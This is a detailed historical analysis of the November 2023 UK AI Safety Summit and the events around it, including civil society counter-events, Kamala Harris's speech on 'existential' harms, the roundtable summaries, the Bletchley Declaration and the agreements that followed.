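The technology researcher Rachel Coldicutt announced the AI and Society Forum on 7 October, after people in civil society had spent the summer trying to make the government's summit wider and more transparent. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023), she called AI safety mainly a question of power and influence. Her organisation, Promising Trouble, offered free tickets to campaigners and others without the backing of large institutions. About 150 people came on 31 October, and 40 contributors led 18 sessions on subjects such as policing, borders, labour organising and global inequality (Coldicutt, *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, 2023). Australia's industry and science minister, Ed Husic, visited that afternoon before representing his government at Bletchley.

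In one 45-minute workshop, participants drafted alternative agendas for the summit. The organisers started with the 12 challenges that MPs had listed in August and added some of their own, and participants then proposed more. The five themes that won the vote all came from outside the MPs' list: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, reports that participants thought the MPs' challenges focused too much on things and too little on people. Their complaint extended beyond the summit's choice of risks to the MPs' broader agenda, which did not deal directly enough with who would hold power over AI.

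The Citizens, the campaign group that had investigated the taskforce's advisers, held the People's AI Summit online on 30 October. The speakers included Amba Kak of AI Now, the computer scientist Deborah Raji, Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, and the actor and director Alex Winter. In its press release, *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety Summit*, The Citizens made four demands:

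- competition that would break up monopolies
- regulation that put privacy and safety first
- aggressive oversight to prevent discrimination
- urgent measures by the large platforms against AI-generated election disinformation

These were more specific than the open letter's request to be included. The Citizens also bought digital advertisements accusing Sunak of letting technology companies set the agenda, and aimed them at people in and around Bletchley Park (The Citizens' *The People’s AI Summit*).

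### Influence on the summit and on policy

Researchers at King's College London, some of whose colleagues took part, thought the Fringe had brought different communities together. They noted that Google DeepMind had appeared beside much smaller groups such as the Public Law Project, which monitors the government's use of AI. The programme supports their view. Over five days, people publicly discussed nearly every subject that critics said was missing from Bletchley.

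There is much less evidence that any of this affected the summit. A draft of the Bletchley Declaration had been circulating since mid-October, governments published the final text on the Fringe's third day, and the People's Panel made its recommendations the day after the summit ended. The organisers could have held the panel a month earlier to try to change the declaration, but the panel's members could not then have reviewed the summit.

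People who attended more than one event could still carry ideas between them. Kak and Raji spoke at the People's AI Summit and then went to Bletchley, where Raji was part of the American group. On the summit's first day, Marietje Schaake of Stanford raised calls to give randomly selected citizens a role in AI advisory bodies, and the next day she spoke at a Fringe session that the People's Panel attended. This is the clearest link between the panel's cause and the summit, but she may not have got the idea from the panel, which had been meeting in person for only a day. According to Neff, an investor and Google DeepMind's head of policy invited a small group from the summit and the Fringe to dinner later in the week. Such contacts mostly helped people who were already well connected.

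In its foreword, *Perspectives* welcomed signs of the Fringe's concerns, including bias, privacy and skills, in the government's February 2024 response to its white paper consultation. But the white paper had already discussed bias and privacy seven months before the Fringe, so their reappearance does not show that the Fringe had any effect. The paper's civil society contributors wrote that the public and civil society were still absent from decisions on AI policy, and that much of the work shown at the Fringe depended on goodwill and lacked proper funding.

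The Fringe therefore widened the public debate but, as far as the record shows, did not change what the government did. The panel's proposal for a lasting public role had still not been adopted when a later report, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, urged the government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI. The Fringe returned on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the next summit, in Seoul, as a half-day event with two main panels (AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024)).

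## Kamala Harris's London speech, 1 November 2023

On the afternoon of the summit's first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made one of the critics' main points in a 15-minute speech at the US embassy in London, some 50 miles from Bletchley. She went to the summit the next day in place of President Biden. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the audience for the speech at around 250. It included the former prime minister Theresa May and people from companies, universities and civil society.

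Harris's press secretary, Kirsten Allen, announced the speech on 26 October, the day Sunak gave his own, and described the trip as advancing American "global leadership" on AI (Allen, 2023). In a letter of 31 October, some Democrats in Congress pressed Harris to use the trip to address existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities, which they said needed urgent attention (Markey and Jacobs, 2023). The letter was written a day before she spoke, so it is unlikely to have shaped the text.

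### The argument

The transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with the benefits Harris expected from AI, such as new medicines, better harvests and help with the climate. She then warned of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound and said they demanded global action.

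There were also "additional threats", she went on, which were already doing harm and which "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples:

- an older man whose healthcare plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs
- a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition
- people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-made falsehoods

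After each example, she asked whether the harm was not existential, first for the man, then for the woman, the father's family and democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

Harris spent the rest of the speech on who should act. She described AI companies' safety commitments to the White House as only a first step. She called for legislation, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and democracy. Six days earlier, Sunak had argued against rushing to regulate.

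Harris had been developing this argument for some time. In the briefing that Bilbassy-Charters passed on, a White House official said the vice-president often asked "existential to whom?", and also asked whose interests AI served and who had been at the table. The last two questions resemble the complaints in the open letter.

The British government's original list had two risks, misuse and loss of control. Harris accepted that misuse was a profound risk but did not mention loss of control.

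### Two meanings of "existential"

The technical sense of "existential" concerns humanity as a whole, but Harris used the word more broadly. In her use, a threat is existential *for* a person if it could destroy their life as they know it, and *for* an institution if it could destroy that institution. Human extinction is the special case in which the threat is existential for everyone.

Harris first said that present harms "feel" existential to many people, which is hard to dispute because it describes how victims experience them. Moments later she asked whether the harms *are* existential for the victims. That is a stronger claim, and her examples support it unevenly. Losing health cover can kill a sick man. Wrongful imprisonment can wreck a family, though a court may eventually free the father. Her fourth example, about democracy, comes nearest to the technical meaning of "existential",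 since a permanent worldwide loss of democracy might count as a collapse of humanity's prospects, though a single election distorted by fake videos would not.

Harris's speech applies the word "existential" to three scales of harm: the end of humanity, the deaths of millions and the ruin of one life. The word was already being used loosely before she extended it to individuals, since a weapon that endangers "the lives of millions" is usually considered a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

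By the autumn of 2023, the word "existential" could get a prime minister's attention, and Harris used it in a wider sense to claim some of that attention for people whom the summit's scope had largely left out. Her wider meaning also corrects a habit of judging harm only by the number of people affected. A man who loses his health cover does not lose less because few others lost theirs, and the harm to him is certain, whereas an AI-designed plague was still a forecast. Harris made this case without calling the larger dangers imaginary, as some critics had.

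When "existential" is used this broadly, it no longer distinguishes between scales of harm. If it describes both a faulty insurance algorithm and an engineered pandemic, it doesn't help an official decide how to divide staff and money between them. Harris said governments "must manage all these dangers". That is a fair statement of duty, but it doesn't settle what a two-day summit with one agenda should put first, which is what the organisers and critics disagreed about.

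The wider meaning also makes it harder to see that different harms need different remedies. Testing whether a new chatbot could help someone with pathogens does not help the father misidentified by a police camera. His case calls for limits on police use of facial recognition, a right to challenge the match and perhaps compensation.

Someone who ranks risks by scale would probably reply that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people is, on average, as bad as the certain death of eight million, before counting anyone who would have been born later. On that view, Harris's examples count in proportion to the number of people who suffer them, but calling them existential does not give them more weight. Extinction also differs in kind, because no court or later government could reverse it.

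This reply depends on the probability it assumes. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a billion gets eight expected deaths from the same calculation, and many AI ethics researchers thought the chance negligible. Another objection does not depend on probabilities. A state that imprisons an innocent man has wronged him and owes him a remedy, whether or not a bigger danger exists elsewhere. Harris, a former prosecutor, chose examples that fit this second objection, but she did not state it explicitly.

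People who fear extinction need not have objected to Harris's list. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes that danger very seriously, complained in *On the UK Summit* that the Bletchley Declaration had stopped at "catastrophic" harm. But he also dismissed the supposed trade-off between present and future risks as "itself a distraction from doing good things". Someone with his views would object to Harris's vocabulary rather than her policies.

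### What she announced

Harris brought several policies with her, building on the executive order that Biden had signed two days earlier. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) gives the details of the four main ones:

- **A US AI Safety Institute.** It would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Like the British institute it would test models for dangerous capabilities. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content.
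- **Draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI.** In fields including benefits, policing, immigration and employment, agencies would have to assess a system's impact, consult the public and offer people a way to appeal.
- **A commitment on military AI.** Thirty countries, among them Britain, France and Japan, had joined a political declaration that the United States first made in February. It calls for legal review, rigorous testing and proper training of personnel. China was not among them.
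- **More than $200 million from ten philanthropies.** The money was for work on democracy and rights, workers, transparency, innovation in the public interest and international rules. One of the ten, the Mozilla Foundation, was also the main funder of the People's Panel that was meeting in London that week.

The draft rules came closest to addressing the harms in her speech. They targeted a government's own automated decisions, the subject of Open Rights Group's complaint about British public bodies. But they would bind only federal agencies. Most American police officers work for cities, counties or states, and many health plans are private, so the rules might well not have covered the father and the older man. The woman threatened with deepfakes would have got little protection from any of the four measures. To protect people like these, Harris needed the legislation she was asking for,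 which only Congress could pass.

### Support for the critics, or a claim to leadership

Her office wanted people to notice the argument about present harms. The White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future* said she had "defined AI safety" and listed press coverage, including a New York Times headline about existential harm being "already here". The Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024) reprints Politico's report from the day, which called her remarks a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit. White House officials told Politico that the remarks were deliberate. Frank, writing for CSIS, thought she had arguably given a more diplomatic version of what many sceptics of the summit believed. On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023), an American campaign group, and 19 other advocacy organisations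 wrote to thank her.

Harris agreed with the summit's critics about which risks mattered, but did not support their complaint that civil society had been excluded. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (2023), given at Bletchley on 2 November, she praised Sunak for including civil society and said it had been an American priority that civil society should "have an equal voice at the table". The open letter's signatories had asked for almost exactly that and thought they had been refused it. According to Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, aides said Harris would tell a closed session that no conversation about AI's future could sideline workers, though the summit's published guest list included no trade unions.

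Harris also used the speech to claim American leadership, and her aides made little effort to hide it. The official quoted by Bilbassy-Charters said she would "re-assert" that leadership and present domestic American policy as a model for the world. Another official, referring to the message to other countries, told Politico, "You're picking up what we're putting down". In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that the United States had "cut across the summit" and that its timing was insensitive. Sunak had promised the world's first AI safety institute less than a week before the Americans announced their own.

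Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) reported that Harris had invited several research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that day, which meant some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. A source in the British technology department said the department would "obviously prefer" that they stay.

The hosts were gracious in public. Sunak told Harris that evening that her speech was "incredibly significant", according to *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023). A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier and had planned to announce it during the summit, so it is unlikely that the announcement caught the hosts by surprise. This does not show that Downing Street welcomed the rest of the day's programme, and officials would have denied a quarrel either way.

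The two readings are compatible. Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders about AI in July, so her interest in present harms predated the trip. But a wider definition of safety also suited the US government, which had a broad executive order to promote, and it made Britain's frontier-only agenda look narrow.

Responding to reporters at Bletchley, Matt Clifford rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks, as he would again before MPs. He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones: "These are near term risks." Harris had broadened "existential" to include present harms, and Clifford was similarly broadening "near term" to include frontier risks. He had a point about timing, but the prospect of a dangerous model next year doesn't address complaints about biased models already in use.

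Critics attacked the speech from opposite directions. In the Spectator article *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), Colwell called it "14 minutes of waffle" and criticised Harris for falling back on civil rights when the technology might kill everyone. He also objected that people already lose their health cover and go to prison by mistake without AI. This is true, and good software might reduce such errors, but one faulty system can repeat the same mistake for every insurer or police force that buys it.

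In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that Harris had taken the risk of extinction too seriously. He contrasted her with Sunak, who had said that some experts thought extinction would never happen. Castro feared that talk of extinction would put governments off adopting AI. Harris did not mention those experts' doubts, but Castro based his case on her sentence about threats to humanity and left out her turn to the additional threats, which took up more of the speech. Republicans mostly circulated clips. The Washington Examiner (2023) reported that the party's national committee had shared her lines on disinformation and the climate.

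### The comparison in Parliament

The clearest British echo of the speech came on 8 November, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian of DSIT. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, used the American announcements to press Mian on what the UK's institute was for. He said the US institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters including discrimination, and asked whether the British one would do the same.

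Mian said it was slightly too early for a definitive answer. He suggested that the institute might one day study whether AI adds to risks in the financial system and pass its findings to regulators. Clark replied that the US was "getting on with it" and that Britain was behind, although Donelan had claimed Britain could move faster because its organisation already existed.

Mian then cited the government's algorithmic transparency record, in which public bodies describe the automated tools they use. Clark noted that it was voluntary, that only six reports had appeared in more than a year, and that ministers had not mentioned it in the white paper. He read out some of the uses covered by the American draft rules, including predicting offenders, matching faces, deciding immigration status and screening tenants, and asked whether bias in such systems was not a safety matter. Mian agreed that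 safety "includes issues that are presenting now". Clark asked where the equivalent directions to British regulators were. Mian was "not certain" that they were needed, and said the Information Commissioner had already explained, without waiting for instructions, how data protection law applies to AI.

Clark overstated the American lead. White House officials had promised regulators guidance, which is weaker than the "directions" he spoke of. The American safety institute was a week old and had issued nothing, and the rules for agencies were still a draft. But his underlying point was sound, because the Americans had at least planned for their institute's work to reach the regulators who deal with discrimination. Mian could not say whether Britain would do the same.

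Mian was also inconsistent about the meaning of "safety", the word Harris had tried to redefine. A few minutes before agreeing with Clark, he had told another MP that the gap in British policy was "on the safety side", and that the government would rely on existing regulators for "non-safety issues", which he equated with the deployment of AI. Tenant screening is a deployment issue, so by that account it belonged to regulators applying voluntary principles. By the account he gave in agreeing with Clark, it was a safety problem, which might put it within reach of an institute with £100 million. His example of the Information Commissioner did not resolve this, because that office enforces data protection law, and a tenant rejected by a biased system may need equality law instead.

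## Inside the summit, 1 and 2 November 2023

On the first day of the summit, Wednesday 1 November, ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners discussed frontier AI in roundtables. On Thursday, Rishi Sunak held a much smaller meeting with governments and AI companies, while ministers met separately under British chairs.

The UK government's programme divided Wednesday's roundtables into two sets of four. In the first set, delegates discussed misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. In the second, they discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, recalls 35 delegates at each roundtable. Four roundtables of that size would have included nearly all of the about 150 people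 at the summit, so the four in each set almost certainly ran in parallel. A delegate discussing bioweapons would therefore have missed the session on elections and inequality.

Journalists could not attend the roundtables. Officials discussed short summaries with the chairs, and the UK government published the summaries the same day. These are the main public record of the roundtables, but they do not show who held a view or how many people agreed with it.

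### Misuse, loss of control and society

The three roundtables closest to the public argument reached quite different conclusions.

| Subject | Chair | The danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Slight help to attackers already, and growing | Urgent research and testing, with government action to back up company safeguards |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Nothing existential from current models, but uncertain for future ones | Secure testing, limits on what people hand over to AI, possibly a pause in some development |
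| Society | Marietje Schaake of Stanford | An "existential threat" to democracy and rights from known models | Existing laws, better evaluations, careful public procurement, a role for citizens |

The group on loss of control was the least certain about its danger but considered the most drastic response. Its members thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and that greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, "may be suitable" while research continued. These views are consistent if a loss of control would be irreversible, because waiting for certainty would then mean acting too late. Outside the gate that day, a few protesters from the campaign group Pause AI were calling for a pause. Like the open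 letter's signatories, they thought the government was doing too little, but they were worried about a danger the signatories considered speculative.

Schaake's group was much more definite. It concluded that frontier AI already posed societal risks amounting to an existential threat to "democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Kamala Harris used "existential" in a similarly wide sense in London that afternoon. The claim was stronger than any Teo's group made about systems that existed at the time, and the summary offers no evidence for it. There was good evidence in 2023 that chatbots gave biased answers and could produce convincing falsehoods, but not that they might end democracy. The group's proposals were more modest. It wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, and to use their own purchasing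 to show how systems should be evaluated.

In October, officials listed bias among the society roundtable's topics, but they left it out of the session's description when they published the summary. In the summary itself, the word appears only in a line about the opportunity to use AI to address "societal bias". Matt Clifford's later account of a demonstration on class bias indicates that delegates did discuss the subject, so the omission may reflect little more than the brevity of a page of bullet points. None of the eight summaries mentions trade unions or workers' rights.

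Outside the closed sessions, the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters, including Computer Weekly, that companies had presented safety policies that "sound very nice, but it's a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She said the companies claimed to need more time to test their models before governments regulated, but also said they could only test them properly by releasing them to ordinary users. She wanted regulation "as fast as we can", and wanted trade unions, workers and ordinary people at future summits.

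Even the roundtable Michelle Donelan chaired on developers' policies concluded that these policies did not replace the need for governments "to set standards and regulate". The scientists' roundtable, under the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, put the burden of proving safety on the companies selling AI and warned about concentrated power. In her public report at the end of the day, McLean asked "Whose conversation is this?" and said the most important issue was inclusion.

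### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments published the declaration on the first day, before most of these discussions could have affected it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has ten paragraphs and covers present harms before frontier risks.

In the second paragraph, the governments noted that people already used AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice. In the third, they acknowledged significant risks "in those domains of daily life" and welcomed recognition that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy needed attention. They called all these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

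The declaration's fourth paragraph covers "particular safety risks" at the frontier, which it defines almost exactly as British officials had in September. The governments named misuse and problems of control, and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though the declaration never uses the word "existential". They called work on understanding these risks "especially urgent".

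What the governments undertook to do comes later, and mostly concerns the frontier. They did resolve to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", but through existing international forums, which is where the British had wanted to leave everyday harms. For frontier AI they agreed an agenda with two parts:

- to identify shared safety risks and build a scientific understanding of them
- to build their own risk-based policies, including tests, more openness from developers, and expertise within government

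They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. There was no agenda, research network or next meeting for bias and privacy.

Even the frontier commitments were light. Each country could follow its own approach, and none promised a law, a sum of money or a deadline. The governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage[d]" them to be open about how they would meet it. The governments therefore agreed only to a loose programme of work on frontier risks, and they did acknowledge the other risks.

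Some critics were pleased all the same. Jack Stilgoe, who had objected to the summit's scope in October, said he was "pleasantly surprised" at the range of risks, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter, noted that the text recognised many existing harms before focusing on the frontier. The governments used the word "inclusive" six times in it, about growth, countries, research and dialogue, but did not mention workers or any group that AI had harmed.

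### The communiqué from inside the summit

The same day, some of the campaigners and researchers at Bletchley issued their own statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Despite its title, it was issued with another day of the summit to go.

These signatories were attending the summit and asked for enforceable rules, whereas the open letter had asked for inclusion without proposing any law. They wanted governments to begin by enforcing existing law, then require independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and use, establish redress and legal liability, and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They wrote that voluntary measures had not worked as well as binding ones. They compared AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, where they thought safety regulation had helped innovation. The comparison supports independent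 testing in general, but aircraft regulators test against agreed standards, and none yet existed for general-purpose models.

They also gave a reason for a claim that the open letter's signatories had only asserted, that dealing with present harms prepares governments for future ones. They argued that society would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow" if it lacked the institutions, laws and powers to deal with today's. This argument is about which problems to address first, and people who think the later problems are real can accept it.

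They set three priorities for international work, including for any institute that came out of the summit:

1. Researchers should examine AI systems where people use them as well as in laboratories, and should ask whether AI is the right tool for a task in the first place.
2. Research that informs policy should be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access to systems and data.
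3. Governments should act now where the evidence is already sufficient, starting with mandatory transparency and testing.

The call for independent access was the hardest for the British government to accept, because its testing relied on the companies' goodwill. The signatories wrote that companies could not "assign and mark their own homework", a comparison Clifford had made before the summit and van Huffelen made that day. Clifford used it to argue that government experts should test models under voluntary agreements, while van Huffelen and the signatories wanted the law to require more.

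The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduces its signatories as organisations and experts "based across the UK and USA". They wrote that the government had invited only "a small subset" of civil society, so theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not represent the communities that AI affected. They particularly regretted the absence of people from outside the rich countries of the Global North. This was partly a complaint about the guest list, but it also made it harder for officials to treat the signatories' presence as proof that the summit had consulted everyone.

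Press reports gave a different number of signatories. Scientific American counted 11 organisations, but the published text lists 12 signatories, of which seven are organisations and five are individuals:

- **Organisations:** the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK
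- **Individuals:** Camille Francois, Alondra Nelson, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake

The magazine also reported that the signatories had accused the summit of doing the world a disservice by focusing on future risks. Their wording was milder. They asked governments to deal with "the full range of risks" and accepted that potential harms from frontier models might have motivated the meeting.

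That wording helps explain why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the most surprising signatory, backed the call to put regulation of well-established harms first. The Centre is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI and biotechnology, and it had no obvious interest in playing down catastrophic risk. Its signature is evidence that people can worry about extreme risks without treating biased welfare software as a side issue. It also shows that the two traditions could agree on independent testing, legal liability and regulators with real powers.

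One signature cannot show that the whole field agreed. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were both on the summit's guest list and neither signed, though they may not have had the chance.

### The second day and Amba Kak's speech

Sunak's meeting on Thursday produced an agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement names the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had agreed to the declaration the day before, was not among them. The statement also names nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

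The participants agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments would make sure that models developed in their own countries had outside evaluations, and planned to share the results with countries where companies would release the models. A country like Britain, whose people mostly used American models, therefore needed the cooperation of the US government and the companies.

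Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, pointed out that Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed from the access that three of these companies had promised in June. The agreement did bring in more companies and governments. Sunak also did not say whether governments would get the models' weights or only be able to send the models questions.

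Amba Kak, whose AI Now Institute had signed both the open letter and the communiqué, spoke to the leaders and executives that day about concentrated corporate power rather than bias or extinction. In the AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she said that people at the summit treated progress as inevitable and linear, with larger scale bringing more capability. But larger scale also requires more chips, cloud computing and data, which a few companies control, among them Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so each increase in scale would tend to strengthen them. She warned that this was bad for innovation and national security, created single points of failure in the financial system, and was worst of all for democracy.

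The testing agreement would not address this problem, because a model could pass every test for bioweapons and bias and still add to it. Kak wanted governments to use competition policy, and cited steps that American and British regulators were already taking. Someone mainly worried about catastrophic risk could reply that more competition might make things worse, because rivals would have less time for testing. Clifford expected commercial pressure to have that effect on OpenAI. Kak did not address this trade-off in her remarks, though binding rules for every developer would ease it.

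She also said she was "one of woefully few civil society voices" in the room. She hoped that the next summits, in South Korea and France, would include more of the people affected by AI and be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

Kak welcomed the testing agreement's move towards independent tests but called a voluntary consensus among companies "fragile" until legislators wrote it into law. She asked whether evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection to be independent, and what would happen if they found something harmful. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy, because the agreement dealt with the next generation of models.

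According to the UK government's summary, some ministers in the parallel session that Donelan chaired were worried about deepfakes and disinformation in the many elections due the following year. They said these risks were "already materialising" and called for rapid joint action by governments and industry. Other ministers discussed what AI could do for public services, healthcare and the climate.

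### What the summit produced

Besides the declaration, governments left Bletchley with three main results.

| Outcome | What it involved | Coverage of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | Ten countries, the EU and the main developers would cooperate on tests of new models | Significant societal harms from the next generation of frontier models |
| UK AI Safety Institute | A permanent government body to test and study advanced AI | Bias, discrimination, privacy and psychological effects of advanced models |
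| "State of the Science" report | A review of existing research, led by Yoshua Bengio | Only as part of the risks of frontier AI |

In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described the institute as a permanent footing for the Frontier AI Taskforce. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to be partners. The institute would study capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control. It planned to do some of its work on societal effects after models were released, using incident reports and data on how people used them. This partly met the communiqué's request for research outside the laboratory.

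But in the paper introducing it, the UK government said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. If its staff found that a model discriminated against some job applicants, they could tell the company, a regulator or the public, but could not act on the finding themselves. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office.

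Bengio's report had a similarly narrow brief. The UK government's statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) called for a summary of existing research on frontier AI, without recommendations on policy or regulation. Bengio would have the help of a group of academics, an advisory panel of government representatives and a British secretariat. Leaving out recommendations made it easier for countries as different as China and the United States to support the work. An interim edition came out in May 2024.

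Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

In the chair's summary, the UK government listed much bolder ideas than these, which participants had raised and would discuss again at later summits. Several participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually. Some suggested presuming that certain models were dangerous until their developers proved them safe, and others wanted governments to test models during training. These proposals came out of a discussion of frontier risk, but they have a lot in common with the communiqué's demands. The governments present had not agreed to make any binding rules.

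The summary also records that participants wanted current harms tackled "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as risks at the frontier. But all three results dealt with present harms only where advanced models caused them, and none would have helped the open letter's loan applicant or the worker fired by software. Officials could reply that helping those people was never the summit's purpose, but they had now put their names to a statement that the two kinds of risk deserved equal urgency.

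### How participants judged it

Margetts had arrived with low expectations because of the "narrow focus" on existential risk, which was far from her own work on AI in government, but she came away thinking that "the day did feel important". She was impressed to hear senior American and Chinese representatives speak from the same platform, and she found the roundtables well chaired. Delegates disagreed about which international body should lead, making cases for at least eight. She disliked hearing speakers repeat that "science fiction has become science fact", but she thought research on existential risk was worthwhile however likely one believed the risk to be.

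Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was not persuaded that extinction was a serious prospect either. Writing for the Blavatnik School of Government after attending the first day, he described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among three groups. "Doomers" feared an existential threat, while optimists, Meta prominent among them, saw few serious dangers. He placed himself between them with the "securo-pragmatists", who saw a series of separate, manageable problems. He thought the summit was a very good idea and, on the whole, well executed. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he called it "a good start" but wanted a broader conversation, not one captured by the existing technology giants.

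Both objected to Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk after the summit. Margetts was uncomfortable that a political leader was questioning a technology magnate "and not the other way around".

Several people who took AI's extreme risks seriously were enthusiastic about the summit. Bengio, who had just accepted a leading role in the follow-up, told DW (*AI*, 2023) that it was a "historic moment" because governments were starting to take the risks seriously. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, praised the quality of the discussions to Perrigo but added that the summit was not the place "where policy gets made in practice".

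Others were less satisfied. Vidushi Marda of RealML, who is based in Bangalore, asked Perrigo why most of the civil-society delegates at a supposedly global meeting were American or British. She said most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque" to delegates like her, even from inside the room. Her remark suggests that a place at a roundtable gave little influence over a declaration that governments had negotiated beforehand. Kak told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", though she welcomed what she saw as a late shift towards nearer-term risks. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought the summit had covered too many topics to make progress on open-source models, which is a fair warning to those who wanted an even wider agenda.

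Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the roundtable on national policy, reported for her organisation, the Partnership on AI, that her group clearly saw a need to avoid a binary choice between current and future harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches extreme risks from AI at Cambridge, similarly wrote in the university's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that such risks "must not distract from existing challenges" such as bias and election misinformation. He also gave a reason to doubt voluntary measures. When he and colleagues compared six large AI companies' safety policies with the best practices the government published before the summit, none met them all. Britain's four national academies, two of which had hosted preparatory events, also asked for action on both near-term and longer-term risks in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

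Martin thought the real dispute was over the "balance of finite effort" between the two kinds of risk. He offered a precedent from his own field. A decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" and worked to prevent a catastrophe that never came. They gave too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which let criminals and foreign states steal data on an industrial scale. Martin had run a national security agency, and his example illustrates the distraction that the summit's critics feared. But one false alarm about a different technology is weak evidence that the warnings about AI were false too.

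## From Bletchley to Seoul, November 2023 to May 2024

Six days after the Bletchley summit ended, an MP asked Matt Clifford whether the next two, in South Korea and France, would also focus on safety. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the hosts would decide, but that both had accepted "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit". Emran Mian added that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by going first. The second summit opened on 21 May 2024 as the AI Seoul Summit. Its title no longer included "safety", which was now one of three themes, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Britain co-hosted the event, so it shared responsibility for the change.

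### Britain between the summits

On 6 February 2024 the UK government published its response to the consultation on its white paper. Officials sorted the risks of AI into societal harms, misuse and "autonomy risks", their new name for loss of control. The societal harms included workplace surveillance, which the government's discussion paper for Bletchley had left out, and discrimination in recruitment. The government promised to give employers guidance on both that spring. The five principles for regulators would still have no legal force.

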